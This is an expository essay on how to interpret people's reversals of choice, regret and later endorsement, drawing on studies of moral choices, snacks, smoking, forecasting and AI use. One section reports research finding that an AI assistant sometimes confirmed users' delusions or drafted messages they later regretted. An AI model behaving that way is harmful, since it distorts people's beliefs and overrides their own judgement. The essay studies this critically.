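People also reverse their choices without any intervention, such as being paid to stop a behaviour or talking to a chatbot. Someone who picks one option on Monday and the other on Thursday may have thought it over, given in to temptation or never had a firm view. Any claim that an event changed people's preferences has to allow for these reversals, so it helps to know how common they are and what causes them.

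### The same two patients, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs appeared in every session. In one of the harder pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more afterwards. On average, participants gave their own most common answer to this pair 86% of the time. On three easy pairs, they did so at least 99% of the time.

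The easy pairs suggest that carelessness explains few of the reversals on the hard pair. A person who clicks at random gives their usual answer half the time, so a 1% rate of unusual answers on an easy pair implies random clicking on about 2% of trials. That would account for only about 1 percentage point of the 14% reversal rate on the hard pair. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

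Keswani and colleagues then ran a larger version. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients who could differ in eight ways, including years of life gained, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. For each of these,

response stability = times the person gave their most common answer ÷ times they saw the pair.

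Average stability ranged from about 80% to 94%, depending on the pair, which gives the reversal rate of 6–20%. The scale is a little misleading because even random choices produce a most common answer. Someone who saw a pair ten times and tossed a coin each time would score about 62% on average.

People reversed most on the pairs they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, used the weights to score both patients, and counted a pair as difficult if the scores were close. They argue that this link shows the reversals are not just random noise. But a noisy chooser whose values never change would show the same link. In the standard model that they use to measure difficulty,

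chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is A's score minus B's. With a gap of 4, the person chooses A 98% of the time. With a gap of 1.5, they choose A 82% of the time. They would therefore reverse on 2% of occasions for the first pair and 18% for the second, although they weigh the features in the same way throughout.

A reversal rate, like sensitivity to a default, largely measures how close the options are in value to the person choosing. Comparing reversal rates between two choices is therefore informative only if the options are about as close in one choice as in the other.

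Response stability also does not depend on the order of the answers. Someone who chooses A six times and then B four times scores 60%, and so does someone who scatters four Bs among six As. The first person has probably changed their mind, while the second was probably undecided throughout. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing how often answers differ within a session, which lasted about 22 minutes, with how often they differ between days. Few people revise their moral views that quickly, so disagreement within a session roughly measures noise. Only the additional disagreement between days would suggest a real change.

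### Simpler rules and shifting ones

To see whether people were changing how they decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical rule to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then checked how often the rules from two sessions would agree about new pairs of patients:

model stability = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two rules agree on 85% of new pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7.

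They divided participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups. In the table, a rule is complex if it spreads its weight over many features.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Rules from different sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | A fairly simple rule became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | A more complex rule became simpler |
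| Unstable | Stable | 55 | A complex rule hardly changed |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most complex rule kept shifting its weights |

Noise could produce much of the shift in weights in the last group, even though the shift looks like a series of changes of mind. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, and if the answers are noisy, the estimates will vary even when the person's values don't change. Consistent with this, response stability and model stability were strongly correlated, at 0.65. Keswani and colleagues also measure the shift in weights by adding up squared changes from session to session. That total can never fall, so it will rise for anyone whose weights are hard to estimate.

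There is better evidence that some people's preferences really changed. Model stability was lower for sessions further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues also trained simple AI models to predict each person's choices. For the last group, a model trained on one session made more errors as the person answered more questions, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions tested. If the changes were pure noise, the error rate should have stayed about the same. However, growing tiredness could also explain the trend, since people become harder to predict as they answer more carelessly.

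Even a real change in someone's rule would not show whether the new rule deserves more deference than the old one. Suppose a participant begins by counting patients' drinking and criminal records against them, and by the end of the fourth session looks only at years of life gained. The participant may have concluded that doctors shouldn't punish people, or may be tired of reading eight lines about each patient after 240 comparisons. Keswani and colleagues accept both explanations for the people whose rules became simpler. An AI system should probably follow the later rule if the participant changed their mind about punishment, and the earlier rule if they were tired.

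Inviting the participant back after a month to judge a few cases with plenty of time would help show why the drinking and the crimes had stopped mattering. If they matter again, the cause was probably tiredness. If they still don't, the participant has probably settled on a view, or at least a habit.

Inconsistent answers are also ambiguous, because people may give them when they have no settled view yet or when they take each case seriously and resist any formula. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving people without a settled view more cases until they form one, and showing the others their own inconsistencies. They conclude that choices alone don't show why people changed. Even knowing why wouldn't always be enough to tell whether a change was legitimate.

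### Planning fruit and eating chocolate

The kidney choices involved no obvious temptation, so their reversals had no particular direction. Revisions of plans often have one. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose either fruit or something like a Mars bar or crisps, to be delivered a week later. When the researchers returned, they denied knowing what anyone had picked and let everyone choose again.

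Of 200 people asked a week ahead, 99 planned to have fruit. On the day, about 70 of them took an unhealthy snack instead, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. The share choosing fruit fell from about 50% to just under 20%. Random error is a poor explanation for this shift, because it would have moved similar proportions of both groups.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute the result to present bias, which also makes smokers put off quitting. In their example, fruit brings 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 later, while an unhealthy snack brings 100 at both times. A present-biased person counts later benefits at half their value.

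| | Fruit | Unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| Value a week ahead | ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Value on the day | 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 | 100 + ½ × 100 = 150 |

This person plans to have fruit and then eats chocolate, having learned nothing in between.

The plans also depended on a passing state. Among people who would receive their snack just after lunch, 26% of those who planned it just after lunch chose an unhealthy one, compared with 44% of those who planned it late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. This is a reason not to treat the plan as the person's real, considered judgement and the revision as a lapse.

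### How consistent people could switch

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, object that people with no self-control problem at all could produce the same kind of data. In the working-paper version, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) construct an example to match the snack study. On the day, a person has an 80% chance of enjoying the unhealthy snack 1 unit more than the fruit. They also have a 20% chance of feeling so full of rich food that they would enjoy it 5 units less. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel can only compare the averages:

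0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

The unhealthy snack is slightly worse on average, so they plan to have fruit. They will probably be a little disappointed with the fruit, but they avoid the risk of a much worse outcome. Suppose 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel.

| | Share of everyone | Plan | Choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know they will want the unhealthy snack | 49.6% | Unhealthy | Unhealthy |
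| Know they will be full | 12.4% | Fruit | Fruit |
| Don't know, and turn out to want the unhealthy snack | 30.4% | Fruit | Unhealthy |
| Don't know, and turn out to be full | 7.6% | Fruit | Fruit |

About 50% plan to have fruit and 20% choose it, as in Amsterdam, and nobody switches to fruit. The working paper gives the share who switch as 38%, but that figure includes people who turn out to be full and keep their fruit. The correct figure is 30.4% (0.38 × 0.8), but the correction doesn't affect the argument.

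Everyone who switches in this example has learned how they feel that day, which is relevant to the choice, so their change is informed. About 60% of those who plan to have fruit switch (30.4 ÷ 50.4). If we assume that 80% of present-biased people with the same plan would switch, seeing someone switch has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favour of present bias.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a result about *single-peaked* preferences. A person has these when the options lie along a line, such as how much of a job to do today, and they have one favourite and like options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences between two snacks are always single-peaked. For such preferences, the data rule out a consistent person only if, for some pair of options, the person ranks X above Y in advance and then always ranks Y above X when the moment arrives. If even a few people in otherwise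 identical circumstances stick to their plan, the data are compatible with consistency. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans in which the reversal always happens. Consistency can be rejected in somewhat more cases when preferences don't have a single peak, but they think it is not much easier.

The theorem shows what is possible rather than what is likely, because it sets no limit on how strongly people may feel. Let s be the share of occasions on which a person still prefers fruit. A consistent person will plan to have fruit only if, on those occasions, they dislike the other snack more than (1 − s) ÷ s times as much as they enjoy it on the rest. When s is 20%, they must dislike it more than four times as much, which is easy to believe of someone who feels slightly sick. If only 1% stuck to their plan, they would have to dislike it more than 99 times as much. An observer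 could reasonably refuse to believe that about a Mars bar, but would be assuming something about the strength of people's feelings, because the choices show only which snack they prefer.

Read and van Leeuwen have some evidence against the idea that people were merely finding out how hungry they would be. One group planned just after lunch and received their snack just after lunch a week later, so they could predict their hunger from how they felt when planning. Of the 37 people in this group who planned to have fruit, 62% still switched. They might have learned something else, such as that they were having a bad day, but appetite is the most obvious uncertainty in a choice between snacks.

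Strack and Taubinsky reply that unpredictable changes in taste seem to be large. They cite a food-delivery experiment that measured twice how likely people were to switch to unhealthier food, and found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.33 between the two measurements. They square these figures to estimate that stable differences between people explain 4–11% of the variation in revisions, which seems too low. If both occasions measure the same stable trait equally well, the correlation itself is the share that the trait explains, which would be 20–33%. Most of the variation still comes from something else. However, if everyone had equally weak self-control, it would not appear as a difference between people, so these figures can't show how much of the average shift towards unhealthy food is due to weak self-control.

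Measuring present bias separately is more promising. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023) measured it with two questions that had real stakes, and combined the answers with records of what people bought and ate in a field experiment. The measure strongly predicted food choices, including several patterns that suggest self-control problems. Unpredictable changes in appetite would not explain this link, but a third factor might. For instance, people who are short of money this week might both want cash sooner and buy cheaper, less healthy food.

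Strack and Taubinsky themselves think revised plans have some value as evidence. In most studies, people revise towards whatever is more immediately gratifying, and Strack and Taubinsky consider this unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Estimates that depend on what people learned

Economists have used revised plans both to detect present bias and to measure it. In a typical experiment, people divide a boring job between two dates and can change the division when the first date arrives. Strack and Taubinsky consider a worker who plans to do half the job on each date. When the first date comes, the worker on average chooses to do 45% of the job that day, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The question is what this implies about the present-bias factor β, which is below 1 for a bias towards the present and above 1 for a bias towards the future.

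The answer depends on what the worker found out between making the plan and revising it. The table gives some of their estimates, all from the same data. The two columns differ in how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant.

| What the worker learns by the first date | β if unpleasantness rises slowly | β if it rises quickly |
|---|---|---|
| How hard each day will be, with the two days unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
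| Only how hard the first day will be | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard both days will be, where the second is the first multiplied by a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard the first day will be, which predicts an even more extreme second day | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the first day will be, which predicts a less extreme second day | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A researcher could therefore conclude that the worker has a severe bias towards the present, hardly any bias, or a strong bias towards the future.

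In the appendix to the published paper, Strack and Taubinsky derive the formulas behind these figures. Let x be the share of the job that the worker does on the first date, m the average of log(x ÷ (1 − x)) and v its variance. In this example m is about −0.2 and v about 0.25. For the first three rows of the table, if unpleasantness rises slowly, the formulas are

log β = m = −0.2,

log β = m − v/2 = −0.325,

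log β = m + v/2 = −0.075.

The second formula subtracts v/2 because, in the model, a few terrible days pull up the average difficulty, so the typical day is easier than average. A consistent worker who learns only about the first day would therefore usually find it easier than expected and do more than planned. The actual worker did less, so the bias must be stronger than it first appears. In the third row, the second day usually turns out easier relative to the first than the average suggests, so even a consistent worker would often postpone some work, and bias accounts for less of the shortfall. In the last two rows, the estimate can be arbitrarily large or small, depending on how closely the two days are related.

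Real data also leave a wide range of possible values for β. For one well-known experiment of this type, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that β could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme 20% of individual estimates.

### Putting a price on the snack

Researchers can learn more by asking how strongly people prefer an option, as well as which one they prefer. Suppose a researcher asks a person, a week ahead and again on the day, how much money they would give up to have the fruit rather than the unhealthy snack. The money changes hands later, and the amounts are small enough that a dollar should be worth the same to the person whether they are hungry or full. If the person is consistent, the amount they name in advance should equal the average of the amounts they name on the day.

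Take the feelings from the earlier example and measure them in dollars. On the day, the person values the fruit at $5 more than the unhealthy snack with probability 0.2, and at $1 less with probability 0.8. The average is

0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20.

In Strack and Taubinsky's example, a person plans to have fruit but switches four times out of five. A consistent person should offer 20 cents in advance, but this person offers $1 and is therefore inconsistent. Someone who offered 20 cents would make exactly the same choices, so only the amount offered distinguishes the two.

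Even so, someone who offers $1 may have misjudged their chance of feeling full, rather than been swayed by immediate pleasure. Strack and Taubinsky define consistency to include correct beliefs about how likely each feeling is. If the person thought the chance was one in three, rather than one in five, $1 would be the right price: ⅓ × $5 − ⅔ × $1 = $1. The researcher could check by asking how often they expect to feel full. Someone who answers correctly and still offers $1 is more likely to have a self-control problem.

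The method needs something whose value to the person won't change between the plan and the revision, such as a small amount of work a year from now. It doesn't have to be money, and large sums would be a poor choice because a person who loses their job during the week will value them differently.

Another test is to offer people a way to commit to their plan. The uncertain person in the example should refuse, since being able to change their mind is worth 0.8 units to them on average. But a refusal is weak evidence against present bias, as with other commitment devices. Strack and Taubinsky also show that adding data on commitments to data on revised plans still doesn't determine the size of the bias.

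### Changing one's mind without becoming surer

Just as an advance price should equal the average later price, a rational person's belief today should equal the average of what they might believe later. If they think an event is 70% likely, their belief tomorrow may be higher or lower, but it should be 70% on average. Otherwise they could predict which way they will change their mind, and they should change it now. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this fact to test whether people change their minds too much.

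Write p for the person's belief that something is true. Then

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p,

uncertainty = p × (1 − p).

Augenblick and Rabin show that for a rational person, the expected movement in beliefs equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who learn should therefore, on average, become surer as they change their minds.

Suppose a woman's belief that a certain candidate will win goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.3, back to 0.8 and finally to 0.5. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.09, or 0.68. Her uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so there was no net reduction in it.

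That isn't enough to call her irrational, because the equality holds only on average. Someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both come up heads starts with a belief of 0.25. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, although no single run of tosses produces that figure.

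A rational person who starts at 0.5 has an expected movement of at most 0.25, so their movement could reach 0.68 in up to 37% of cases (0.25 ÷ 0.68). Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit for beliefs that end in certainty. If such beliefs start at 0.5, their total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. The woman would have to go through her sequence more than three times to reach that. The test works best on many sequences together.

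In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event also tended to show large movements on others, so excess movement seems to be partly a personal trait. Errors in reporting a belief also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to account for the whole 20%.

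The test also misses some cases. Someone who updates sensibly on polls for the wrong district will pass, unless the researcher adds the true result to the end of the record. Someone who updates sensibly on some of the news but never sees the rest will also pass.

Applying this test to preferences would require strong assumptions, including that the preference can be right or wrong about some fixed fact, such as whether the farmer who moved to the city would be happier there over the next ten years. A desire to eat something right now can't be right or wrong in this way. The consistent people in the snack example may want chocolate on Monday and fruit on Tuesday all their lives without becoming surer of anything, and there is nothing wrong with that. The test would be better suited to their estimate on Monday of how much they will enjoy chocolate on Friday afternoon.

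The researcher would also need to know the scale, because a valuation, unlike a probability, has no fixed limits. Large swings in a probability are suspicious because it must stay between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without further information, any sequence of expected values could be very likely for a rational person. If the researcher also measures how unsure the person is, the equality holds again, and expected movement in the valuation should equal the expected fall in its variance. Suppose the farmer thinks city life will be worth about the same as country life, give or take 10 points, which is a variance of 100. If the estimate then goes up by 5, down by 5, up by 5 and down by 5, the movement is the sum of the squared changes, which is also 100. A farmer who had learned that much should on average be nearly certain by now. If many farmers moved this much and were still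 unsure by 10 points, noise or passing moods would be a better explanation than learning.

Slow drift would look different. Suppose a man's belief that the city is the better place for him goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as he takes on his neighbours' opinions. The movement is only 0.04, while his uncertainty has fallen by 0.16, so he has become surer than his changes of mind can justify. One such sequence is weak evidence of drift, because learning sometimes looks the same. A person who fears that the city will be dangerous should become slightly more confident in it after each month in which nothing happens. But that person would also run a small risk each month of a bad experience that sharply lowered their confidence. If hundreds of newcomers became steadily more certain and hardly any had such a setback, their growing confidence probably didn't come from sound learning about the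 city.

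## Regret and endorsement in surveys and usage records

Choices often fit several explanations. Asking people whether they regret a choice or are glad of it may not show which explanation is right, because people can regret a sound decision or be glad of a bad one.

### Smokers who wish they had never started

The strongest case for taking regret seriously comes from smokers. In late 2002, interviewers telephoned more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia and asked whether they agreed that they would never have taken up smoking if they had a second chance. Fong and colleagues (2004) report in *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* that about 90% agreed in each country. They argue that this casts doubt on some economists' view that starting and continuing to smoke is the best choice for the smoker.

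*Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports that a lower share of smokers, 71.5%, regretted starting in a 2014 national survey of American adults. The two surveys may have differed in ways other than date, so this doesn't show that smokers have become more content.

An economist could reply that a smoker loses nothing by stating regret, and that it may feel like the respectable answer to give a stranger on the phone. The question also concerns a past decision. Someone can regret buying a house and still not want to sell it, and a smoker can wish they had never started but think quitting now would be too unpleasant to be worth it.

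Even if every answer is sincere, regret this common can't do much to show which smokers are compulsive. Suppose half of them are. For 90% of all smokers to feel regret, at least 80% of the other half must feel it too:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%.

The likelihood ratio in favour of compulsion is therefore at most 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25. With the 71.5% figure, it could be as high as 2.3. Regret is more useful for comparing smoking with other activities. If hardly any gardeners wish they had never taken up gardening, addiction is an obvious candidate to explain the contrast with smokers.

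### Why a lack of regret is weak evidence

Fong and colleagues interviewed only current smokers, so their sample left out people whom smoking had killed and people who had regretted smoking and quit.

Surveys that leave out people who quit can make regret look rare. Suppose 1,000 people start playing a phone game and 400 come to regret it. If 300 of those 400 delete the game, only 14% of the 700 players left to survey regret playing. If the game is so hard to give up that only 40 delete it, 38% of the remaining 960 do. A low rate of regret among current users may just mean that quitting is easy, while a high rate is some evidence that it is hard.

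People may also come to like what they can't undo. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print two of their own photographs, then asked them to give one up. Some students had a few days to swap prints, while others had to make a final choice. Over the following days, the students who couldn't swap came to like the print they had kept more than those who could, and the difference remained after the deadline for swapping had passed. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, didn't expect the chance to swap to matter.

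In a second experiment, students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned whether they could exchange their poster only after choosing it, so this can't have affected which one they picked. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it an average of 0.7 places higher than before, while the others hardly changed their ranking of it. Yet when Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to 89 other students, two thirds said they would rather be able to exchange.

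The groups were small, the choices were between pictures, and the main results only just reached statistical significance. If the same thing happens with larger decisions, people who believe they can't quit a habit may come to accept it and then report in surveys that they are content. An observer could offer them a way to quit and see whether they stayed content. But the offer itself might make people less fond of good choices, as the chance to swap seems to have done with the prints.

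People don't come to accept everything they are stuck with, however. Nobody can undo having started smoking, and most smokers still regret it.

### Being glad of a choice one should not have made

People may be glad of a choice because it turned out well, or because it changed what they care about. Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that a person can reasonably be glad of something they should not have done.

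One example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she waits until she is older, she will be a better mother and have a better education. But if she has the child now, she will love him and won't wish she had waited, because a child born later would have been someone else. She can correctly predict that she will be glad, but this is not a good reason to conceive. Her later preference will be reasonable because she will love her son, but she doesn't have a son to love yet.

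Her reasoning relies on the principle that if she will reasonably prefer something later, when she is no worse informed, she should prefer it now. Harman thinks a similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But whom a person loves changes over time, and this partly determines what they can reasonably want.

Harman also applies the argument to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and are later glad they did. That example is more controversial because it assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear.

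Changes of character raise the same problem. Someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority might foresee that joining the army reserves would make them tough and respectful, and that they would come to value those traits. After a year of service, they could sincerely tell an interviewer why they were glad to have joined, with plenty of experience to support it. Harman doesn't think this future approval is a good reason to enlist.

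The strength of the feeling doesn't show which choice was better either. Harman imagines a mother of four who knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child, because she will love it, but only mildly glad if she doesn't, because being prudent rarely stirs strong feelings.

In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that people who are deeply attached to something in their lives are committed to affirming what made it possible, even if that was bad. For example, a man who met his wife and closest friends through an online game may be unable to wish that he had never played it, even if he played compulsively for years and lost two jobs over it. His lack of regret would show how much he values the people he met, but not why he kept playing.

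Still, being glad of a choice is often good evidence that it was the better one. In Harman's everyday example, someone works on a paper instead of going to the cinema, and will be glad because working really was the better choice. Knowing how the person would have felt after choosing differently helps to identify such cases. If they would have been equally glad either way, their gladness has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about which choice was better.

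Nobody can report on a life they didn't lead, but researchers can compare people who were assigned to different paths at random. Suppose a boarding school picks its pupils by lottery. If the winners are glad they went and the losers are just as glad they stayed at home, their answers don't show which was better. It is much better evidence for the school if the winners are glad and the losers are sorry. Harman leaves open whether even this pattern could mislead, since some experiences might give people a reasonable aversion to a choice that was right.

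### Regretting a sound decision

People may also regret a decision only because they were unlucky. Suppose an operation relieves severe pain for 95 patients in 100 and makes it worse for the other five. Those five may well wish they had refused, even though they had the same information as the other 95.

Researchers who study medical decisions often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, a short questionnaire that Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients say whether their decision was wise and whether it did them a lot of harm. Both answers count towards a single score, so a patient who chose wisely but had bad luck will tend to score higher for regret than one who made the same choice and recovered. An interviewer could separate a poor decision from a bad outcome by asking whether the patient would decide differently knowing only what they knew at the time.

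Hindsight makes smokers' regret similarly hard to interpret. A man who started in 1940 may regret it because he later learned that smoking causes lung cancer. His regret is then a sign that he took in relevant information, and doesn't show that he started compulsively. Whether he smokes compulsively now depends on why he hasn't stopped.

Regret can also be a product of drift. Fong and colleagues found that smokers were more likely to express regret if they believed smoking was not socially acceptable. Some of them may have regretted smoking because they had weighed the harm it does to others. But a woman who moves from an office where everyone smokes to one where nobody does might start calling her smoking a mistake because her colleagues do. Asking her in private would reduce the pressure to agree with them, but it would not help if she had already absorbed their view.

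Regret may grow with time even when a person learns nothing new. Harman discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a patient wakes up unsure whether they had a very painful operation yesterday or are about to have a less painful one. Most people would hope that the worse operation was already over. Similarly, a sixty-year-old smoker has had forty years of cigarettes and may have most of the illness still to come. They might wish they had never started, even if they would have accepted the same trade-off at twenty with full knowledge. Older smokers did express more regret, but they have also had longer to become ill and to fail at quitting.

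### More dependent and less enthusiastic

Few studies have followed the same AI users long enough to see whether they come to regret their use. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults three times over 14 months. All had taken part in a five-week experiment in summer 2024, in which some used a chatbot every day for social and emotional conversations and the rest used AI as they normally would.

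| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Motivation to use AI (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Dependence rose and enthusiasm faded, but negative attitudes fell slightly more than positive ones, so these people had not turned against AI. They may just have got used to it. The pattern is therefore not clear evidence that they wanted AI more while liking it less. The attitude questions were also about AI in general, and someone can grow tired of hearing about AI while valuing the assistant they use at work.

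The changes were small. Average dependence ended less than 2 points above the lowest possible score, and it rose for only 41% of people. The averages don't show whether the same people lost enthusiasm. Suh and colleagues had no comparison group that avoided AI, so they can't separate the effects of using it from the effects of a year in which AI systems changed rapidly. Of the 149 people who completed the original experiment, 35 skipped the final survey. Those 35 were younger and more impulsive on average than the rest, and more likely to have reported a mental health condition.

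The final survey also measured problematic use, with statements such as "I devote excessive time to AI conversational agents despite problems". Only seven people scored above the middle of the scale. Scores correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). How often someone uses AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether they have a problem. People answered all these questions at the same time, so it is unclear whether the problematic use came before or after the other patterns of use.

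Suh and colleagues did not ask about regret. They also dropped a statement about failed attempts to cut down from the questionnaire on problematic use, because it overlapped with a question about loss of control in their measure of dependence. Reports of repeated failed attempts would have been especially informative.

### What people told Claude afterwards

Usage records can show regret that people express without being asked. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values.

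One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each risk. For example, it was meant to rate the risk to beliefs as severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating would count as close enough whether the person had chosen "mild" or "severe".

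Severe risks were rare. The most common was to people's beliefs and appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the harm had happened and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and for actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), but found none for moral judgements.

Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, most of those who had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, still held them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

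The method partly explains this contrast. The researchers treated regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values, so they were bound to find regret in those conversations. They could detect a false belief from what the person did because of it, whether or not the person regretted anything.

Part of the difference is probably real. Someone whose partner blocks them over a message quickly learns that it went badly, while someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them may take every new event as confirmation. Their lack of regret is therefore almost no evidence that the belief is well founded. Regret about a message may also partly reflect bad luck. If the partner had replied warmly, the same person might have been delighted with Claude's wording.

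Approval ratings have similar limits. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, possibly because many had come back to complain. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

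The records can't show how common regret is. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they would miss someone who complained in a new conversation a week later. They would also miss anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but told only a friend, or who stopped using Claude. They expect the true rates to be higher than the ones they measured.

### When regret is strong evidence

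Regret is better evidence of compulsion if the person expresses it repeatedly, gives something up to act on it and still fails to stop. Repetition helps to rule out regret that only reflects a bad mood. Giving something up, for instance by paying for a limit on one's own use, answers the objection that regret is easy to express. Failing to stop matters most, because someone who regrets a habit enough to spend money on quitting would normally quit.

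The invented figures below show how much this might matter for a smoker, if half of all smokers are compulsive. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the observer knows | Chance if compulsive | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker regretted starting when asked once | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| They said the same at four interviews over a year | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
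| They also gave up money or time to try to stop | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| They relapsed several times while still wanting to stop | 30% | 2% | 15 |

Working out a separate ratio for each sign and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the signs tend to occur together. For example, Fong and colleagues found that smokers who had tried to quit more often were more likely to feel regret.

Most compulsive smokers in this example never show the full pattern, some because they have given up trying to stop and others because they never wanted to. Its absence is therefore weak evidence against compulsion (a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 98, or about 0.7). The pattern is also little help in finding drift, since people whose tastes have slowly changed usually like their new tastes.

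An observer should also ask why the person went back. Someone who deletes an app three times and reinstalls it each time because their child's school sends messages through it is not compulsive. Reinstalling it alone at midnight, reading it for two hours and deleting it again in the morning is much harder to explain as anything but compulsion.

Some conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as showing severe reliance come close to this pattern. In them, people kept returning to Claude for advice about everyday decisions after saying they meant to act independently. With users' permission, a company could follow the same accounts for several months and look for people who cancel a subscription, set a limit or say they want to stop, and then come back. It could then ask them whether they had changed their minds.

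## What behaviour alone cannot identify

A question is *identifiable* from a type of data if ideal, unlimited data of that type would single out one answer. More data reduces the effect of chance, but even years of records on every user cannot distinguish between explanations that predict exactly the same records. Behaviour alone cannot always show whether a choice reflects what a person wants or a mistake, whether past experience changed the person at all, or whether a change was legitimate.

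### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a smoker always takes a cigarette over a stick of gum. Let R be how much each option is worth to the smoker, say 1 for the cigarette and 0 for the gum. A perfect maximiser of R takes the cigarette.

Now reverse the sign of the values, so that the cigarette is worth −1 and the gum 0, and suppose the smoker always picks the worst option available. A perfect minimiser of −R takes the cigarette too. The option with the highest R always has the lowest −R, so the maximiser and the minimiser will agree on every choice they ever make. Other explanations also fit:

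| What the smoker values | How the smoker chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette 1, gum 0 | Takes the best option | Cigarette |
| Cigarette −1, gum 0 | Takes the worst option | Cigarette |
| Cigarette 0, gum 0 | Takes cigarettes whatever they are worth | Cigarette |
| Cigarette 0, gum 1 | Takes the best option unless a cigarette is within reach | Cigarette |

The last row describes a compulsion.

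Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call the decision procedure a *planner*, p, which turns a person's values R into a policy π, a complete description of what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and wants to work out the planner p and the values R. But any values are compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore R and always produce π. This holds even though the observer already knows everything the person would ever do, including what they would say. Saying "I wish I could stop" is also behaviour, and it is consistent with every row of the table.

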